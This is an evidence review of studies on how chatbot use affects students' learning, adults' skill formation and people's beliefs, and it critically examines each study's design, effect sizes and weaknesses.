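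An earlier, much larger estimate received wide attention. In May 2025, Wang and Fan combined 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 SD, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026). That effect would move a student from the middle of a group to about the 81st percentile. Critics argued in *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* that the analysis contained many errors, including in the data taken from the original studies.

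The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026. In its notice, the journal cited only "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis", as Government Technology reported, so readers can't tell from the notice how far a corrected estimate would fall. By then, people had accessed the paper 492,000 times and other works had cited it 270 times. Readers who find a confident claim that ChatGPT has a large effect on learning may want to check whether it relies on this paper.

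Newer pooled estimates are smaller or less certain. For programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) puts the average effect on learning between 0.06 and 0.21 SD, depending on which one study the researchers leave out. For maths, *LLAMA LIMA* (2026) gives 0.50 SD after adjusting for publication bias, which is journals' tendency to favour striking results. But the margin of error runs from zero to 0.72 SD, so the average could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

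*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found that effects did not differ significantly by subject, AI product, model version or length of use. Such comparisons can easily miss real differences because the studies also vary in many other ways. The Turkish trial is better evidence that a chatbot's design matters, since both versions ran on GPT-4 and similar students at the same school took the same exams.

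## What happens over months of schooling with AI?

In one Chinese county, secondary-school students who started using AI soon scored 18% higher on homework and finished it in 30% less time, but their monthly exam scores fell by 20%. In Sierra Leone, pupils whose maths teachers used an AI tutor in class learned more than pupils in ordinary lessons. The Chinese students chose their own tools and mostly used them unsupervised, whereas the pupils in Sierra Leone worked in class on activities that a teacher had planned.

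### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses records on 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 from September 2022 to June 2025. The local education bureau supplied their scores on homework, monthly closed-book exams and the entrance exams for high school and university. A digital platform recorded when students opened and submitted each homework assignment.

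The researchers used a June 2025 survey to find out when each student had first used AI. Teachers told students to look up their registration date for each tool. About 80% of students had started by the time of the survey, up from almost none in 2022. The students used several Chinese chatbots, including Doubao and DeepSeek, so the results don't describe any single model.

Students started at different times, so Strömberg and colleagues made a separate difference-in-differences comparison for each starting month. For example, if students who started in October 2024 fell from 100 points in September to 81 the following March, while students who never used AI rose from 100 to 101, the estimated effect after five months would be a loss of 20 points. The researchers then averaged these estimates across all starting months. Their comparison group contained only students who had not used AI by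 June 2025, because the scores of earlier adopters might still have been falling.

The table shows the estimated effects as percentages of the average among students who were not yet using AI.

| Outcome | Effect of starting to use AI |
|---|---|
| Homework scores after 6 to 10 months | +18% |
| Time per homework assignment after 6 to 10 months | -30% (from 64 to 45 minutes) |
| Monthly exams after 6 to 10 months | -20% |
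| Entrance exams, all AI users | -7% |
| High-school entrance exam, users for two years or more | -24% |
| University entrance exam, users for two years or more | -18% |

The loss on entrance exams probably grew more slowly because these exams cover several years of material. A student who started using AI in January 2025 had already learned most of it. The 24% fall in performance on the high-school entrance exam by June 2025 applies only to the earliest users, though some accounts of the study, such as *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026), present it as the overall fall.

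The 20% fall in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 SD, a very large effect for education research. The effect is so large in SD partly because each monthly score is an average of seven to nine subjects, and averages vary less between students than scores in one subject do. In maths alone, scores fell by 22%, or 0.84 SD. Strömberg and colleagues point out that their 20% loss is close to the 17% loss in the Turkish trial of GPT-4, but the Turkish loss was only 0.19 SD, less than a quarter of the Chinese loss in maths.

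### Would these students have declined anyway?

Before adopting AI, students' exam scores differed by only about 0.2% from those of students who never adopted it, and the two groups' scores moved together for the ten months before adoption. This is good evidence that the adopters weren't simply students who were already falling behind. It can't rule out a sudden change in a student's life that led to both AI use and worse results.

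In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes gives an example of such a change. Many Chinese parents move away for work, and the children they leave behind tend to do much worse at school. Some of those children might turn to AI for help with homework, and the effect of their parents' absence would then be mistaken for an effect of AI.

Strömberg and colleagues have a fairly convincing answer to the objection that events such as family crises or illness caused the falls. Among students who were not using AI, only five had a fall of more than 20% over six months. If such events often caused falls this large, the researchers should have seen many more of them in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone used AI. And since 80% of students eventually adopted AI, most of the county's students would have had to suffer some other misfortune around the month they started using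 it. Demombynes accepts that such events probably played only a minor role.

The researchers also checked whether AI users might have lowered their classmates' performance or led teachers to write easier exams. Students who never used AI did no worse in classes with more AI users. The loss was 23% on exams that all the county's schools shared, much the same as on the monthly exams that teachers wrote themselves. This partly answers Henkel's concern, in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?* (2026), that the paper gives little information about the quality of the exams.

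The starting dates are a more serious weakness. Students reported them in June 2025, when they already knew most of their results. A student whose scores had collapsed the previous autumn might have remembered starting to use AI then. Such errors would produce steady scores before the reported date and a fall after it, even if AI had no effect. Students who checked their registration dates should have made fewer of these errors, but the researchers don't know how many did.

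The earliest dates are particularly hard to believe. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that students who said they had started in October 2022 had lost about 25% by early 2023. But ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, and students in mainland China needed a VPN to reach it. Doubao did not launch until August 2023. A few students may have managed to use ChatGPT that winter, but it's hard to see how it could have caused such a large loss so quickly.

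This matters for the entrance exam results, because the losses of 18% and 24% come from students who said they had started by June 2023. The researchers also had no series of earlier entrance exams to check for a prior decline. The monthly exams from 2024 and 2025 are better evidence. For students who had started five months before June 2025, the estimated loss was 16%. Unsupervised AI use probably reduced learning in this county, but the size of the loss is much less certain than the paper's narrow margins of error imply.

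### Students who finished their homework quickly

Students who did not use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for a homework assignment, and those who took longer tended to do better on both homework and exams. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished in under 50 minutes and 50% in under 45. These fast finishers probably had chatbots do their homework, since they scored very high on it, about as high as the chatbots could have alone, but very low on exams.

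AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on each assignment had similar exam scores to non-users who spent the same time. Their homework scores were higher, so at least some of them were probably using AI for it. Their earlier exam scores were close to average, so they had not been unusually good students. But they may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn from a chatbot. If so, forcing fast finishers to spend an hour on each assignment might not bring their exam scores back up.

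The lost homework time seems too small to explain the whole effect. Students spent about 42 to 44 hours a week in class and on their main homework, and AI saved them 2.2 to 2.8 of those hours, or 5% to 6%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework contributes more to learning than its share of the week because it makes students recall and apply what they were taught. Skipping it may also make the next lesson harder to follow. Students who used AI for weekend homework may also have used it for smaller weekday tasks, which the platform did not time. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

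The estimated loss rose with AI use, from 5% for students who said they used it for up to an hour a week to 30% for those who said they used it for five hours or more. Losses averaged 27% in social sciences and 9% in Chinese. The top third of students by starting score lost 24%, compared with 16% for the bottom third, perhaps because the top students had been learning more from their homework.

### Word problems with and without supervision

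In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a very different set of records, ten years of data from ALEKS, an online maths program that more than four million US students use each year. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require reading a plot and moving parts of it on the screen. A change in the curriculum or in students' general ability should affect both kinds of problem, while copying from a chatbot should mainly affect the word problems.

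After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by about 2.8% per quarter, or 27% over the eleven quarters to autumn 2025. The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade, where children have less freedom to use a chatbot. According to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, the typical time per word problem fell from about four minutes to less than three.

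More than 400 US colleges also use ALEKS for tests that place new students in maths courses. Some students take the test under supervision and others alone. The table shows how word problems changed relative to graph problems over the same number of quarters.

| Placement test | Time per word problem | Odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | -12% | +85% |
| Supervised | No detectable change | -25% |

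The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. If students used to get 80% of the word problems right, their odds were 4 to 1. A 25% fall in the odds makes them 3 to 1, or 75% right. FutureEd reports a bigger drop, from about 80% to 60%, but that would cut the odds by more than half, so it can't be the same measure as the paper's main estimate.

The contrast in timing is strong evidence that many students used AI when unsupervised, because if they had simply become quicker at word problems, they should have been quicker under supervision too. The evidence that they learned less is weaker. It comes from only 6,698 answers, and the margin of error runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. The researchers also had no direct record of AI use and could not link each student's practice to their later test.

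A decline in reading skills after the pandemic could also have lowered supervised scores on word problems, which take more reading than graph problems, even without AI. The higher unsupervised scores don't rule this out, because they show only that students probably used AI during the test. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that no single alternative explanation fits all their results, but two separate causes together might. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

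### Teacher-led programmes in Sierra Leone and Nigeria

The results were much more encouraging when teachers planned the work and stayed in the room. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. In each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Guided Learning, a tutoring version of Google's Gemini chatbot. The other classes had their usual lessons. The trial ran from 6 October to 5 December 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro for about six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the rest.

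The researchers asked teachers to use the tutor in two of the four maths periods each week, or 12 hours over eight weeks. A teacher would introduce the topic, have pupils work in pairs with Gemini, lead a class discussion and sum up the main points. Teachers in both groups received the same training, so the training alone can't explain a difference between their classes.

An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the maths tests. Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 SD, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google & Fab AI equate this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of normal progress. That estimate is high partly because their benchmark for a normal year in poorer countries is low, at about 0.15 to 0.21 SD.

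The margin of error is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Many pupils also missed a test, and the AEA RCT Registry lists complete results for 1,423, about 81% of those who enrolled. This could bias the estimate if different kinds of pupils dropped out of the two groups. Google has a commercial interest in the tutor, although using an outside organisation for the tests makes the result more credible.

Pupils used Gemini much more than they had to, averaging about 15 hours, and 69% reached the 12-hour target. Only 5% of conversations were mainly attempts to get a direct answer, and only 2% of Gemini's messages gave a solution. Pupils who were already good at maths gained more, whereas in China the best students lost most.

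*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) tested after-school sessions with Microsoft's Copilot in Nigeria. The World Bank puts the gain at 0.31 SD, slightly more than in Sierra Leone. But after-school sessions also give pupils extra time to study, so a comparison with pupils who go home at the end of the day measures the benefit of the whole programme. A session without a chatbot might have produced some of the same gain.

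### An ignored tutor and a harmful one

Giving pupils an AI tutor achieves little if they don't use it. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, a website with maths lessons and exercises, together with its AI tutor. Pupils seldom used the tutor, and their gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it. This is good evidence of what a school might gain by simply switching the tutor on, but we can learn little from it about what the tutor could do for a pupil who used it often.

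The University of Maryland trial by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, published in October 2026, had a worse result. Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in course sections that had an AI tutor than in those that didn't. Students in the other sections could presumably still use public chatbots, so the trial measured the effect of adding a tutor to the course, not of AI as a whole.

A final grade also measures learning less directly than an unaided test, because it usually combines exams with coursework, and students can do much of the coursework with AI. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* mentions a University of California, Berkeley study of more than 500,000 grades. It found that the share of top grades in courses with a lot of writing or programming rose by 13 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of unsupervised homework.

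If AI had inflated coursework marks in Maryland too, the fall in grades would understate the loss of learning. But grades could also have fallen for reasons other than learning. Access to the tutor sharply reduced students' activity on the university's learning platform. In a course that gives marks for taking part or handing work in on time, less activity would lower a student's grade even if the student knew just as much.

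### Supervision, delegation and the comparison group

The Chinese students could also have used a tutoring version. Strömberg and colleagues note that such tools were often free or cheap in China, but most students preferred general chatbots that gave quick answers. A tutor that withholds solutions can't stop students from delegating their work if they can use another chatbot. Pupils in Sierra Leone had only one tool, along with a partner and a teacher nearby, and they received no marks for finishing homework quickly.

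The comparison groups differed widely, as did the uses of AI. Chinese students who avoided AI spent about an hour on each assignment, so AI users who copied were giving up useful practice. In Sierra Leone, the comparison group had ordinary lessons in a country with few qualified teachers. The classes with Gemini also got tablets or computers, work in pairs and newly designed activities, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of these other changes. A school that already has strong teaching and plenty of computers might gain less.

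The programmes were also short. Pupils in Sierra Leone took their final test at the end of the eight weeks, so nobody knows how much they would remember a year later, or whether they would start having a chatbot do their work once they had one at home. The Chinese data cover a much longer period, but without random assignment.

None of these studies changed only the supervision. Researchers could test its effect by giving every class the same chatbot, randomly assigning classes to use it either in lessons or for homework, and testing all the students without it at the end of the year.

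## Does the way people use a chatbot change what they can do without it?

In a 2026 experiment, adults who had practised fractions with GPT-5 for a few minutes then solved 71% of test problems on their own, compared with 77% for adults who had practised without it. Those who had mostly asked GPT-5 for answers did worst. But they chose to use it that way, and they may have differed from the people who asked for hints. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly steering people towards one way of using the same tool. Steering raised test scores in three of five such experiments on learners.

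### Ten minutes of practice with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 US adults. The team must have collected the data between August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, and April 2026, when the paper did. A different team ran the Maryland trial.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12 problems, a random group of 191 people had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get a correct reply at once. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems without AI. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right.

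The table shows how people did on the three unaided problems in each experiment.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, corrected version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is not a fair estimate because of how the researchers excluded people. To limit the analysis to people who could do basic fractions, they removed anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. But people with GPT-5 could solve the practice problems by copying its answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26%) and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%).

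These exclusions could explain nearly the whole gap. If the two groups began with the same share of people who struggled with fractions, a fair rule would have excluded about 44 of the 185 people left in the AI group. Suppose those 44 solved 10% of the final problems and the rest solved 74%, the same as the control group. The AI group would then average 59% even if GPT-5 had done no harm, which is close to the observed 57%.

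Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a corrected version with 667 new people. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded those who got none right, 41 from each group. The control group also got a sidebar, which showed worked solutions that everyone had already seen. The researchers removed it before the final problems so that both groups' screens would suddenly change.

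The gap shrank to 6 points, or 0.20 SD, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.36. It was about the same size among people who had solved all three easy problems (78% against 85%), so differences in basic skill are unlikely to explain it. Because 12% of the AI group said they had not used GPT-5, the effect on those who did use it was about 7 points. The loss is small but fairly believable for such a short session.

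### Less practice or less persistence?

People who copy answers get less practice, which may be enough to explain lower scores. The first of the three final problems was identical to a practice problem, so anyone who had worked it out a few minutes earlier had an advantage over someone who had pasted in GPT-5's answer.

Liu and colleagues argue that AI also made people give up sooner. They treat skipping as a measure of persistence that doesn't depend on ability, because wrong guesses weren't penalized. But people who don't know how to solve a problem have more reason to skip it, so skipping also depends partly on ability. In the first experiment, the AI group contained more people who struggled with fractions, which could explain some of the extra skipping. In the corrected version, the difference in skipping was only 3 points and was not statistically significant.

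Skips also counted as wrong answers, so the two results overlap. In the corrected experiment, the AI group solved about 79% of the problems they attempted and the control group about 83%. Roughly half of the 6-point gap in scores therefore came from the difference in skipping, which could itself be due to chance.

The reading experiment is better evidence of reduced effort. A further 201 people read pairs of short texts and answered multiple-choice questions, five with GPT-5 available and then three without it. Each question came with new texts, so nobody could reuse an earlier answer. The AI group scored 13 points lower than the control group and skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% for the control group. Both differences were statistically significant. Any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that quickly.

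However, the control group's sidebar gave tips on answering reading questions, such as looking for one detail that makes an option wrong. These tips, which the AI group never saw, may have helped the control group on the final questions. The experiment was also small, and the margin of error on the loss in scores runs from 0.11 to 0.73 standard deviations.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner after using AI. Quick answers may make ordinary effort feel slow, and people who never struggle alone may not learn what they can do. The experiments did not test either idea. Some people may have given up simply because they were annoyed to lose a useful tool halfway through a task that paid the same however well they did. The final problems came right after the AI sidebar disappeared, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts even an hour.

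### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested professional and freelance programmers, who had more experience with AI tools and were given harder tasks. They recruited 52 people who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each person had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, though the researchers worked with Anthropic. Everyone could search the web and was told to work as fast as they could.

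Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points, covered finding errors, reading code and understanding the ideas behind Trio. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, which is about 15 percentage points or 0.74 SD. The paper gives the gap as 17%. In its summary, Anthropic puts the averages at 50% for the AI group and 67% for the control group, but the accompanying chart shows about 65% for the control group, which fits the 4.15-point gap better.

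The AI group took about 23 minutes and the control group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison slightly understates the time saved, because 4 of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time on the second task, while everyone in the AI group finished. Those four had less opportunity to learn about Trio, yet the control group still did better on the quiz.

The two groups differed most on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had more errors to deal with. The typical person in the control group ran into three while coding, compared with one in the AI group. Many of the control group's errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them was good practice for the quiz. Typing out the assistant's code by hand took longer than pasting it but did not lead to better quiz scores, so extra time alone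 doesn't seem to help.

Some people in the AI group noticed that they had learned less. In comments after the quiz, they wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. Turkish students who practised maths with a plain GPT-4 chat had shown no such awareness.

With only 26 people in each group, the size of the loss is very uncertain, and a rough calculation gives a range of 0.2 to 1.3 SD. An earlier pilot with 20 people also found a large loss, so the result is less likely to be due to chance. In that pilot, however, the AI group was clearly faster. Many people without AI had struggled with ordinary Python syntax, so the researchers added syntax hints for the main trial. The time a chatbot saves can therefore depend on small details of the task.

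Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots show that people in online experiments may use AI even when told not to. In one, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after stricter instructions. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment site, where they could check screen recordings. Liu's team mainly relied on asking people not to use other tools. If some of their control group used a chatbot on the final problems, the true loss from practising with GPT-5 was smaller than it appears.

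### Patent lawyers after three months

In the patent trial by Autor and colleagues, lawyers used an AI tool for about three months before the researchers tested them without it. Park (2026) describes the trial in a detailed Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*. Between May 2025 and February 2026, 90 of the 133 lawyers, chosen at random, got InFlow, an unreleased Google writing tool that could revise passages, find inconsistencies and discuss a draft in a chat. During the trial, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro its standard chat model. The other 43 lawyers worked without InFlow.

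At the end, everyone worked without AI to correct a fictional patent application full of errors. Lawyers often correct drafts for colleagues, looking for words such as "must" or "essential", which can make a patent cover less than it should, and for claims that would not survive in court. Two lawyers from another firm graded each corrected draft without knowing who had used InFlow.

| Lawyers | Number who did the unaided review | Effect of having had the tool |
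|---|---|---|
| Seven or more years of experience | 67 | +0.45 SD |
| Less than seven years | 24 | No average gain |
| All | 91 | +0.32 SD |

The figure for all lawyers comes from The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026). Lawyers who had worked with AI for months performed better without it, on average, than those who had not, which is an important exception to the losses in the shorter experiments. Dropout is unlikely to explain the difference, since 69% of the lawyers with the tool and 67% of those without it completed the review.

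The contrast between senior and junior lawyers has received most of the attention. Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, that only people who already had "foundational mental models" improved their underlying skills. This is plausible, because an experienced lawyer can compare the tool's suggestions with a sense of what a good claim looks like, and may learn from the differences. A junior may accept the same suggestions without seeing why they are good or bad.

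But the trial had too few juniors to show much about how the tool affected them. Only 24 did the unaided review, and 7 of those had worked without the tool. A rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 0.9 SD in either direction, so juniors may have gained as much as seniors or lost as much. According to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, the tool produced more strong scores and more weak ones among juniors, but with so few people, that pattern could be due to chance.

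The unaided task may have favoured people who were used to AI writing, because an AI had generated the flawed draft. After three months with InFlow, a lawyer might recognise the mistakes that such tools tend to make, which is useful but isn't the same as having better legal judgement. According to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, lawyers would critique drafts at the start and again three months later. The published results include only the later review, so they can't show how much any individual lawyer improved.

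The three studies' findings are compatible even if AI doesn't affect experts and beginners in opposite ways. The fraction and Trio experiments tested people minutes after a single short session, on the same kinds of problems or ideas they had just worked on, so missing a little practice could matter a lot. The lawyers already knew their trade and kept practising it throughout the trial. The BCG consultants who tried unfamiliar data science tasks with ChatGPT also had only one session, and did no better than the control group on technical questions afterwards.

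### Delegators may have been different to begin with

At the end of the corrected fraction experiment, people said how they had mainly used GPT-5. The table compares them with the control group. The first-test figures are calculated from the average changes that Liu and colleagues report, so they may be off by a point.

| Group | People | First test, before any help | Final test | Skipped on the final test |
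|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly asked for answers | 189 | 76% | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use GPT-5 | 37 | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 76% | 77% | 7% |

This comparison doesn't establish that asking for answers lowered people's scores by about 11 points or that asking for hints did no harm, because the groups may have differed from the start. The 37 people who never used GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than the control group on the final test, and a rough calculation suggests that this is unlikely to be chance. They were probably more determined or better at harder fractions than the average person in the control group. The groups had similar scores before GPT-5 became available, but those scores came from three easy problems, which were too few to reveal such a difference.

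If the first test missed that difference, it could also have missed one between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints. Someone who wants to finish quickly is likely to ask for answers and also to skip hard problems later, with or without a chatbot. The control group presumably included both kinds of people, but nobody knows which were which.

The next table gives two explanations that fit the results equally well. Both assume that people who ignored GPT-5 would have scored 89% anyway, and both produce the control group's average of 77%.

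| Explanation | Answer-seekers without GPT-5 | Hint-seekers without GPT-5 | Loss for answer-seekers | Loss for hint-seekers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only asking for answers does harm | 75% | 76% | 10 points | None |
| GPT-5 harms both groups equally | 72% | 83% | 7 points | 7 points |

In the second case, persuading people to ask for hints would achieve nothing. The second explanation is somewhat less likely, because the hint-seekers scored slightly lower on the first test. But the unexpectedly high scores of the people who ignored GPT-5 are a good reason not to rely on that test.

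The Trio trial has the same problem and far fewer participants. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people in the AI group into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then delegated | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
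| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Got the code first, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Anthropic acknowledges that the analysis doesn't establish whether the patterns of use caused the striking differences in quiz scores, so it doesn't show that people should ask for explanations. A programmer who already understands how such libraries work can ask a good question about concepts and write the rest, while one who is lost may have no choice but to ask the assistant to fix the code again and again. Each could have got the same quiz score without AI as with it.

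In the table, the seven people who asked about concepts scored 65%, about the same as the people who had no AI. So even taken at face value, the table doesn't show that asking about concepts improves learning. The only group that did much better was the two people who got the code first and then asked about it, which is too few to support any advice. The Middlebury College comparison of people who delegated with people who sought explanations was weak for the same reasons.

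### Experiments that steer people towards one way of using a chatbot

Researchers can remove the effect of people choosing how to use a chatbot by giving everyone the same one and randomly assigning some people instructions, prompts or rules for using it. They still have to include people who ignored the instructions in the analysis, or they would again be comparing people who had made different choices.

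Test scores rose in three experiments that changed how learners used a chatbot. Hou gave learners structured prompts to use with the chatbot, and Gallegos gave econometrics students in Chile written guidance. Kreijkes and colleagues required secondary school pupils to take notes while they used a chatbot to study texts.

Two other attempts did not raise scores. Bassner used a scaffolded tutor, which supports learners step by step so that they do more of the work themselves, and Franco and colleagues tried another form of guidance.

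In the course in Chile, Gallegos also tested emails that only promoted the chatbot. Those emails got more students to use it but did not change midterm scores. Since guidance did raise test scores, advice about how to use the chatbot seems to have helped more than extra use of it. Such advice is also very cheap for a school to provide.

The note-taking result is harder to interpret. Taking notes can help people remember a text with or without a chatbot, so the pupils may have gained from the notes themselves rather than from using the chatbot differently. The requirement may also have made them study for longer. Contractor and Reyes list this experiment among those in which students decided how much time to spend, which makes it difficult to tell whether they studied better or just longer. The distinction may not matter much to a teacher, because requiring notes is useful either way if pupils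 have the time.

Bassner's result shows that a chatbot can hold back answers without teaching people more. The tutoring version in the Turkish maths trial likewise prevented a loss but produced no gain. A tutor may therefore stop people from copying without helping them learn.

Guidance can also change how people use a chatbot without improving their results, as happened with suggested questions in the Code in Place programming course. People may follow advice for a few messages and then go back to old habits, or ask for an explanation and barely read it.

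None of this measures how much harm delegation itself does. Suppose 60% of students normally delegate their homework, and guidance cuts this to 40% and raises the average test score by 2 points. If the guidance worked only by reducing delegation, the whole gain came from the 20% of students who stopped delegating, so delegation had been lowering their scores by an average of 2 ÷ 0.20 = 10 points. But guidance may also remind students to study or teach them to plan their work, which would help even those who had never delegated. If this raised every student's score by 1 point, delegation would have been lowering scores by only 5 points. To make this calculation convincing, researchers would need to record how every student used the chatbot and find guidance that changed little besides delegation.

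No simple rule explains which attempts worked. Written guidance succeeded in Chile but not in the experiment by Franco and colleagues. Structured prompts raised scores, but a structured tutor did not. The learners, subjects and tests also differed, and an experiment with too few participants can miss a real gain. Three successes out of five are therefore a poor guide to how often steering would work elsewhere.

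The five experiments are still better evidence than any comparison of people who chose their own approach. Scores sometimes rose when researchers changed only the instructions or requirements, which suggests that how people use a chatbot can affect what they learn. But the experiments don't support the claim that asking for explanations reliably protects people from losing skills. A school that wants to rely on particular prompts or rules should first try them in some of its classes, chosen at random, and then give students in all its classes the same test without the chatbot.

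## Does talking with a chatbot change people's opinions or feelings?

In 2024, a conversation of about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 12 to 17 points out of 100. In summer 2026, eight weeks with a chatbot that quietly argued against people's views on an economic policy moved opinion by about 1 percentage point. Chatbots can be very persuasive when people set out to discuss a subject with them, but most everyday use offers few chances for persuasion. Their effects on loneliness and other feelings look smaller and are harder to measure.

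### Arguing with people about conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each answer in one sentence, and the person rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The analysis covers 2,190 people who gave a rating of at least 50.

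A standard debunking text often misses a person's particular reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. The researchers therefore gave GPT-4 Turbo each person's reasons and rating, and told it to argue against the theory. For example, someone who thought the Moon landings were fake because the flag seems to wave would get an answer about the flag. Each conversation had three rounds. A randomly chosen control group chatted with the same model about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

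In the first experiment, in January 2024, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview. When the researchers contacted people again after ten days and two months, they detected no recovery in belief.

A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims by GPT-4 Turbo as true and one as misleading. Belief did not fall among the few participants who had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments.

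### Which parts of the conversation mattered

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two more experiments with 2,193 people, which changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version | Model | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conversation | GPT-4 | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | GPT-4 | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | GPT-4 | 13.8 |
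| Presented as a debate | GPT-4 | 11.9 |
| People told the AI would try to change their minds | GPT-4 | 9.1 |
| AI told not to use facts or reasoned arguments | GPT-4 | 3.8 |
| Standard conversation | GPT-5.2 | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | GPT-5.2 | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | GPT-5.2 | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The GPT-4 experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, so the other features may still matter a little. Without facts, the AI also told many more stories, which may partly explain the weaker effect. The single message worked about 80% as well as a full conversation, which suggests that the back-and-forth adds fairly little.

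### Chatbots against debaters and fundraisers

If chatbots persuade mainly through facts, a well-prepared person might be just as persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this between October 2025 and May 2026 in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. People recruited online discussed one of ten UK policy proposals by text, without being told whether their partner was human. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people's agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

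| Persuader | Number | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier chats.

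The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write in a short time. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI's advantage might therefore be smaller in a spoken conversation, where people don't have to type.

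The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as whether they thought a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). A persuasive chatbot is therefore not necessarily accurate, despite GPT-4 Turbo's good record on conspiracy theories.

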